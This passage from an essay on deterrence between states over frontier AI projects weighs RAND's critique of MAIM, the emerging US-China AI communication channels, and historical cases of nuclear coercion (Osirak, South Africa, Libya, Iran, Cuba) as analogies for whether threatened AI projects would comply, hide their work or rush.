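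A state whose AI project is sabotaged might also retaliate against the wrong country. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that a state would struggle to credibly threaten retaliation for limited or deniable attacks on its AI projects, since cyberattacks and sabotage can remain covert. This makes covert sabotage tempting to the state making threats, but a state that can't identify its attacker may do nothing or guess.

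A war between nuclear-armed states would endanger projects that passed inspection as well as violators, however the threat was designed. A state that threatens AI projects but wants careful developers to feel safe should therefore rely on penalties it can direct at violators and withdraw, and avoid deliberately raising the risk of war. Threatening to sabotage a nuclear power's most important project still carries some of that risk.

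### RAND's critique and the reply

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes a broader case against MAIM. Its main objections, which Mazarr later restated, are that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. The paper also objects that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. This gives states the incentive to rush described in the worked example.

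The RAND researchers worry most about instability, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would still push frightened states toward early or mistaken attacks. In their view, MAIM makes this situation safer by adding agreed escalation steps, talks about red lines, and verification.

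Other contributors to the volume that includes Mueller's chapter support part of this reply. Sarah Kreps expects miscalculation to come mainly from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. Both dangers could arise without MAIM, but a threat can make them worse, because preparations for sabotage alarm careful rivals too, as the assurance dilemma predicts.

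The reply also compares MAIM with a race in which nobody manages the danger. Talks, agreed red lines and verification could exist without threats of sabotage, as Mazarr's alternative strategy assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would bother with verification without a strong reason, and they expect deterrence to provide one. The United States and China began official talks about AI in 2026, apparently without either having publicly threatened the other's projects, but those talks have so far produced nothing close to inspection.

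On credibility, the two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind the huge data centers used for frontier training. Disrupting a few of these sites is far more feasible than disabling a country's whole AI industry, and a threat against one unsafe training run requires only that limited disruption. This advantage would shrink if states followed *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

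A conduct trigger would also relieve some of the pressure to respond immediately, which comes from the fear that a few weeks' delay will make a response impossible. That fear is reasonable if the rival is nearing the end of a recursion. It is much weaker if the rival has refused an inspector or failed to fix a halt system, because the threatener can spend those weeks checking its evidence.

### What the United States and China have agreed

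Triggers, warnings and assurances have to reach the other government, and until recently there was no regular way to send them. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Stan reports that the two governments discussed guardrails again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing.

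The first official talks of Donald Trump's second term devoted only to AI followed in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in advance that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead them. The talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

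The firmest commitments came at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with another exchange in November. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It does not mention inspections, penalties or a promise not to sabotage AI projects. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

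*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House's version, which has almost the same wording on AI. The main difference is that the American version refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. This hardly matters for an incident channel, but if the United States threatened to punish unsafe work on "super intelligence", Chinese officials would need to know whether the threat covered a few extreme projects or every chatbot.

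Most public information about the November talks comes from Bessent. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

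Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is one official's spoken account, whereas both governments published the September agreements in writing.

### Using the channels for warnings

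The AI dialogue would be the natural place to discuss triggers, since officials could argue about definitions there before anyone had broken a rule, but they would need specialist support. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize a response.

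The incident channel would suit urgent warnings. A threatener might write, "We believe your new cluster had internet access during training. Please explain within 72 hours. We will impose no penalty before then." The target could correct a mistake or report a repair, and the threatener could confirm that the case was closed. The target could also use the channel to ask whether the threatener had caused an unexplained failure. A denial would prove little, but an offer to help find the fault might be more convincing.

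If the same channel carried both threats and voluntary accident reports, companies might stop reporting. The two governments could protect those who report promptly from penalties, as American aviation does. Alternatively, they could send formal warnings through diplomats and keep the incident channel for technical facts.

They would also have to decide how to interpret silence. If staff missed one message in 20 because of a technical fault or a holiday, the lack of reply to one warning in 20 would look like defiance. Requiring the threatener to try a second, independent route before acting would reduce the rate to one in 400 if both routes were equally reliable.

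## What nuclear programs under threat did

No state appears to have openly threatened a rival's AI project over its safety practices, so there is no direct record of how a target would respond. Nuclear weapons programs are the closest comparison. Governments running them faced sanctions, sabotage and bombing, and had to decide whether to comply, hide the work or hurry to finish it. Historians can use captured recordings, opened archives and memoirs to study the internal deliberations behind some of those decisions.

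### Iraq after the Osirak strike

In the 1970s, Iraq bought two research reactors from France for a complex called Osirak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, monitored them, but Israel feared that Iraq would use them to make a bomb. In 1979, Israeli saboteurs attacked the French facilities that had produced the reactor cores. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the complex.

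Israel struck because Iraq's nuclear program was making progress. It made no public threat beforehand and offered Iraq no way to avoid the attack. Two days after the strike, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, announced that Israel would not let Iraq develop a nuclear weapon, and he later said that future Israeli governments would act the same way. Inspection had not protected the reactors, and Begin did not offer to spare inspected programs in future.

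Saddam Hussein responded by devoting more resources to the program and hiding it, according to Pauly, who draws heavily on research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Saddam decided to bury future installations and told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies. They tried several ways of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs), and one worked in January 1986. Israeli intelligence began to hear about the secret enrichment only in 1989.

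Iraq wanted nuclear weapons before the strike. Braut-Hegghammer reports that in late 1979, Iraqi scientists learned that Saddam wanted the program to take a more "strategic" direction, and understood this to mean weapons. The strike may even have delayed the program. By avoiding foreign suppliers afterward, Iraq gave up the plutonium route and large-scale enrichment with centrifuges, and nine years after the strike it still had no bomb. Nobody can know whether it would have built one sooner with Osirak intact. The strike's clearest effect was that outsiders could see much less of the program.

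Iraq's most obvious attempt to rush came after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months, using uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. American air strikes began about five and a half months after the invasion, so the bomb would not have been ready before them even if the effort had stayed on schedule.

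The United States was threatening Iraq over Kuwait, not over its nuclear research. A government that expects an attack may therefore rush to finish a weapon it thinks would protect it, whatever the reason for the threat. Saddam also doubted that withdrawing from Kuwait would help. Three days before the air strikes, he told Yemeni officials that Iraq had no guarantees if it withdrew.

### Iraq under inspection

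After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. If Iraq kept banned weapons or obstructed inspectors, it faced continued sanctions and possibly renewed war. It could avoid these penalties by disarming under inspection. But the United States and Britain would lift sanctions only after complete disarmament, while France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance.

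The threat achieved more than American officials realized. Saddam at first ordered his scientists to resume work on centrifuges, then changed his mind to avoid another attack. He had his banned weapons and many of the records secretly destroyed, hoping that inspectors would find nothing to contradict Iraq's false declarations and would soon leave. At the Rashdiya centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its studs, removed the topsoil and built a replica free of detectable uranium. When Iraq later wanted to prove that it had destroyed its weapons, it had little evidence left.

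Sanctions continued. In a meeting recorded in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and other weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, expecting immediate relief, and again got none. The next year, Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait in a failed attempt to force the Security Council to lift the sanctions.

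Iraq's habit of admitting only what its opponents already knew was clearest in August 1995, when Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Within a week, an Iraqi official had listed the weapons programs Kamil knew about, and Iraq then admitted to all of them. Pauly attributes this behavior to fear of further punishment, but Iraq may simply have lied for as long as it expected to get away with it.

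By 1998, Saddam had concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. The Clinton administration had encouraged this belief by making clear that it would keep the sanctions until he was out of power. He stopped cooperating with the inspectors that year. In 2002, under threat of invasion, he let them back in. He no longer had a weapons program to surrender, and the United States invaded anyway.

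Historians know all this in unusual detail because Saddam recorded his meetings and the invading forces captured the tapes. Even so, they disagree about his motives. Some think the sanctions were too leaky or the military threats too weak. Others think he wanted Iran and Israel to believe he still had dangerous weapons, though Pauly finds no new evidence for this in the recordings. Braut-Hegghammer emphasizes confusion within the Iraqi government, where officials feared that even disclosures Saddam had authorized would anger him. An AI company's staff might be just as reluctant to tell inspectors about an accident that their government did not want to hear about.

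### South Africa's two disputes

Other governments demanded that South Africa end apartheid, its system of white minority rule, and join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which would have opened its nuclear sites to inspectors.

In July 1977, Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had dug two deep shafts while claiming to drill for water. The Soviet Union told the United States, which warned South Africa that a nuclear test, or any further step toward a bomb, would seriously damage relations. France threatened to withhold fuel for a power station. Within days, South Africa promised not to test or develop nuclear explosives.

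President Jimmy Carter mostly wanted to prevent the test. He wrote on a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they needed to save face. They gave up the test but had no intention of keeping their other promises. In April 1978, South Africa's government approved plans to produce nuclear weapons, and it had its first device by the end of 1979. The CIA nevertheless judged that the threat had succeeded.

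South African officials later explained that they had expected punishment whatever they did. Andre Buys, who later chaired a group on nuclear strategy, said that if he had to take the punishment, "I at least want to be guilty." These officials had an obvious motive to blame unfair treatment abroad for their secret arsenal, but South Africa's embassy in Washington had made a similar assessment at the time. However, the defense minister, P. W. Botha, had asked for guidelines on producing nuclear weapons in July 1977, a month before the American warning, so the threat may have confirmed a decision already taking shape.

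Sanctions grew heavier in the 1980s, and the two demands became harder to separate. President Ronald Reagan tried to treat them separately, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto of a sanctions law that covered both. An American envoy told South Africa that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform, so the government could have admitted inspectors everywhere and still faced most of the penalties. It kept its bombs but did not rush to build more. A cabinet review in 1985 had limited the arsenal to seven weapons and scrapped plans to produce plutonium.

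In 1989, a new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided to end apartheid and dismantle the arsenal. By then, the 1986 law had set fairly clear terms for lifting its sanctions. South Africa had to meet five political conditions and, separately, join the NPT. It ratified the treaty on July 10, 1991, and the United States lifted the sanctions the same day.

De Klerk's government still did not dare to admit that it had built bombs, because its officials had watched inspectors destroy Iraq's equipment and feared the same treatment. South Africa therefore dismantled its weapons before letting the inspectors in, and declared its weapons-grade uranium without saying what it had been for. The inspectors concentrated on accounting for the uranium and did not press for a confession. In March 1993, De Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled six weapons. The inspectors then checked the records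 and confirmed that the weapons were gone.

This leniency probably made disclosure easier, but it does not explain why de Klerk wanted to disarm. Pauly accepts that South Africa's domestic politics led to the final decision. White leaders worried about handing nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government, and the decline of the Soviet Union had made the country safer.

### Libya's bargain and what came later

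Libya had bought nuclear equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Early in 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya was under threat because it had secret weapons programs, and it could end the threat by disclosing and dismantling them. In return, it would get better relations and an end to sanctions.

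*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, explains that Qaddafi suspected the United States and Britain of planning to disarm him and then attack. They spent months changing his mind. They excluded officials who might have demanded more from him, and they shared their intelligence about his purchases. In December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its programs, and inspectors helped remove them.

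Qaddafi had seen from the invasion of Iraq what might happen if he refused. Sanctions had also hurt Libya's economy for years, and its scientists had made little progress with the equipment they had bought, so Libya lost fairly little by giving it up. The reassurance may have persuaded Qaddafi to complete the bargain even if it wasn't his main reason for seeking it. Historians rely mostly on the recollections of the people who negotiated the bargain, many of whom had reason to credit their own diplomacy.

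In 2011, Qaddafi's forces attacked an uprising. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, a NATO-led air campaign followed, and rebels killed Qaddafi that October. He had given up his weapons programs at the request of the governments that intervened, although they had not reopened the nuclear dispute. North Korea's foreign ministry quickly cited Libya as proof that American security promises were a trick.

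Those governments could reasonably reply that they had never promised to let Qaddafi kill protesters. But a target deciding whether to comply has to consider every dispute in which it might later need protection. For a Chinese AI project, that would include a crisis over Taiwan.

### Iran before the strikes

In 2002, Iranian exiles revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. The next year, American forces invaded neighboring Iraq. Iran halted most of its organized work on weapon design and suspended enrichment. It also signed the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to more places and information, and applied it from December 2003 until February 2006.

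Iran's halt was partial. It continued some weapons research and kept its enrichment equipment, which it later started using again. Much of the detail comes from an archive of Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018, which researchers can compare with earlier IAEA reports. Fear of invasion is one explanation for the halt. Two others are that Iran had been caught and that Saddam, the enemy who gave it the strongest reason to want a bomb, had fallen.

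In 2015, Iran agreed to strict limits on uranium enrichment and close monitoring. In return, the United States and other powers lifted their nuclear sanctions but kept those over missiles, terrorism and human rights. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* credits the agreement to this separation of nuclear demands from other demands, together with a law limiting Congress's role in sanctions relief and Israel's decision not to attack on its own. Negotiators also made the central demand easier to accept by letting Iran continue some enrichment.

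The United States withdrew from the 2015 deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed them. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022, it removed the monitoring equipment that inspectors had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) wrote that, as a result, it had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and would never be able to reconstruct the record.

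Sabotage seems to have accelerated Iran's nuclear program at least once. In April 2021, an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Within a week, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% that bombs normally use. Iran may also have wanted leverage in the talks about restoring the 2015 nuclear deal, which had just begun, and it did not go on to enrich uranium to weapons grade.

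### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on June 15. The United States joined the attacks on June 22.

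The attacks left a large stock of uranium unaccounted for. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the bombing started. ThePrint reports that this is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, and that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 but agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the bombing had missed (IAEA 2025), but they still could not enter the damaged ones. On November 20, the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling for more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

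Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, with the head of the IAEA there to advise on verification. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked again. Iran had told the IAEA earlier that month that continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable. Whatever its other motives, it could now point to two attacks that had interrupted negotiations. Letting inspectors locate its uranium could also reveal to its enemies where to strike.

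In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The United States could reimpose the sanctions far more easily than Iran could rebuild its stockpile. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume.

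By late November 2026, inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites. Grossi told the board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and argued that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

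The two sides also disagree about what should happen to the uranium. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran refuses to send it abroad. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested in early November that diplomacy could prevent another major round of fighting.

Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether it is now rushing to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said enrichment stopped because of the damage to their plants. Satellite images show activity at a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge program.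 The bombing destroyed much of Iran's capacity to make a weapon quickly, but it also ended the inspections that could have revealed an attempt.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The other cases mostly involve a strong state threatening a weaker one. In October 1962, the United States threatened the Soviet Union, which could devastate it in return. American aircraft had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, while his military commanders urged him to attack. The trigger for the threat was the presence of the missiles, which aircraft could observe.

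Kennedy combined the threat with a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey and a pledge not to invade Cuba, which applied only if the Soviet missiles left under UN observation. Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Cuban leader Fidel Castro then refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet ships carried the missiles home uncovered on their decks, where American aircraft could count them. Both governments wanted a settlement enough to accept this substitute for inspection.

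The Soviet Union had not slowed its work on the missile sites while negotiating. On October 26, the White House announced that the work was continuing rapidly, apparently to make the sites fully operational as soon as possible. Soviet crews may have been following their original schedule, but the American threat gave them good reason to hurry, because a missile that could already fire was much more dangerous to attack than one that could not.

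Soviet archives and declassified American recordings make this one of the best-documented crises in history, but it is still unclear whether the pledge alone would have been enough.

### The cases side by side

The judgments about assurances in the table are rough.

| Case | Trigger | Way out offered | Assurance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet missiles on the island | Remove them | Fairly strong: a public pledge and a secret trade | The Soviet Union kept building, then complied |
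| South Africa, 1977–89 | Nuclear weapons work, alongside apartheid | Join the NPT, but most sanctions also required political reform | Weak | Built weapons in secret |
| South Africa, 1989–93 | The same | Meet both demands | Fairly strong: published conditions | Disarmed first and confessed later |
| Iraq, 1981 | Progress toward a bomb | None | None | Expanded and hid its program |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Banned weapons and obstruction of inspectors | Disarm under inspection | Weak, and weaker over time | Disarmed in secret, then stopped cooperating |
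| Libya, 2003 | Secret weapons programs | Disclose and dismantle them | Fairly strong | Complied |
| Iran, 2003 | Secret nuclear work | Suspend enrichment and admit inspectors | Weak | Halted part of its work |
| Iran, 2015 | Enrichment that could supply a bomb | Accept limits and monitoring | Fairly strong until 2018 | Complied until a year after the US withdrawal |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Nuclear progress | Under negotiation when the attacks came | Very weak | Kept inspectors out of bombed sites |

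### Evidence about promises

The target complied in all four cases with a fairly strong assurance. If assurances made no difference and half of all targets complied anyway, all four would comply about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The pattern is suggestive but weaker than this figure implies, because people judge how believable a promise was after they know whether the target accepted it.

The threateners also offered concessions along with their assurances. Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the 2015 agreement let Iran keep part of its nuclear program. A target might accept such terms because it gives up less or gets more in return, even if it trusts the threatener no more than before. De Klerk might have disarmed South Africa without any foreign promise.

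Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2003 gave up a great deal with little reassurance because both feared a severe attack. But Iraq hid what it had destroyed, and Iran secretly continued some of its work. Such secrecy would be a poor result for a threatener that wanted an AI project to be open about its mistakes.

Iran's deal lasted almost three years before the United States withdrew, and the air campaign against Libya began a little over seven years after Libya's announcement. Both periods are longer than the 18 months that a pledge would have to protect the careful AI project in the worked example. But after the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, the United States' next target may doubt that the United States would hold back even until negotiations end.

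### Evidence about rushing

Nuclear programs under threat more often hid their work than rushed it. Iraq after 1981 and South Africa after 1977 both hid their weapons work and then took years to get results. Neither could have finished before its opponents had time to respond, so speed offered little protection compared with secrecy.

The governments that most clearly hurried were close to finishing, or believed they were. The Soviet missile sites in Cuba needed only days of further work. Iran in 2021 already had the centrifuges and partly enriched uranium it needed to reach 60%. Hussein Kamil thought, probably wrongly, that Iraq could have a bomb in six months. An AI project a few months from superintelligence would resemble these cases more than Iraq's in 1981. Threats that only drive an early project into hiding might therefore make a late one rush.

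Historians may also undercount successful deceptions. American intelligence seems never to have found the plant where South Africa built its bombs. If de Klerk had not confessed, the 1977 threat might still look like a success.

Iraq's crash program is a clear case of rushing, and it shows that a threatened government may break its inspection commitments to save time. But accidents in a bomb program mostly endanger its workers and neighbors, so the case does not show how many safety precautions engineers would skip if an accident could destroy their own country.

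### How far the comparison goes

The table has only nine cases, and they influenced one another, so they amount to fewer than nine independent tests. South Africa hid its past nuclear program because of what it saw in Iraq, and the invasion of Iraq affected both Libya and Iran.

Except for Cuba, the cases mostly involve strong states putting pressure on weaker ones, and even in 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. China could respond to sabotage by attacking American data centers, whereas Iraq couldn't respond to the Osirak strike by disabling Israel's reactor. The risk of retaliation might make the United States more careful to keep its promises, but it also makes its threats more dangerous to carry out.

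Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of being able to weigh the material they track. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025 and had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, so it knew roughly how much to look for even after losing access. In South Africa, inspectors compared the uranium that had entered the plants with what came out, and it still took them until 2010 to conclude that no significant amount was missing. Inspectors can count chips in a similar way, but algorithms have no mass to measure, and copying a model's weights removes nothing from the original.

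Most importantly, the nuclear threats punished governments for approaching or possessing a bomb. Governments have therefore tried to resolve these threats through promises of restraint and inspection, with mixed results. They have not tried rewarding a feared rival for building its weapons more safely, for example by offering to leave its program alone.
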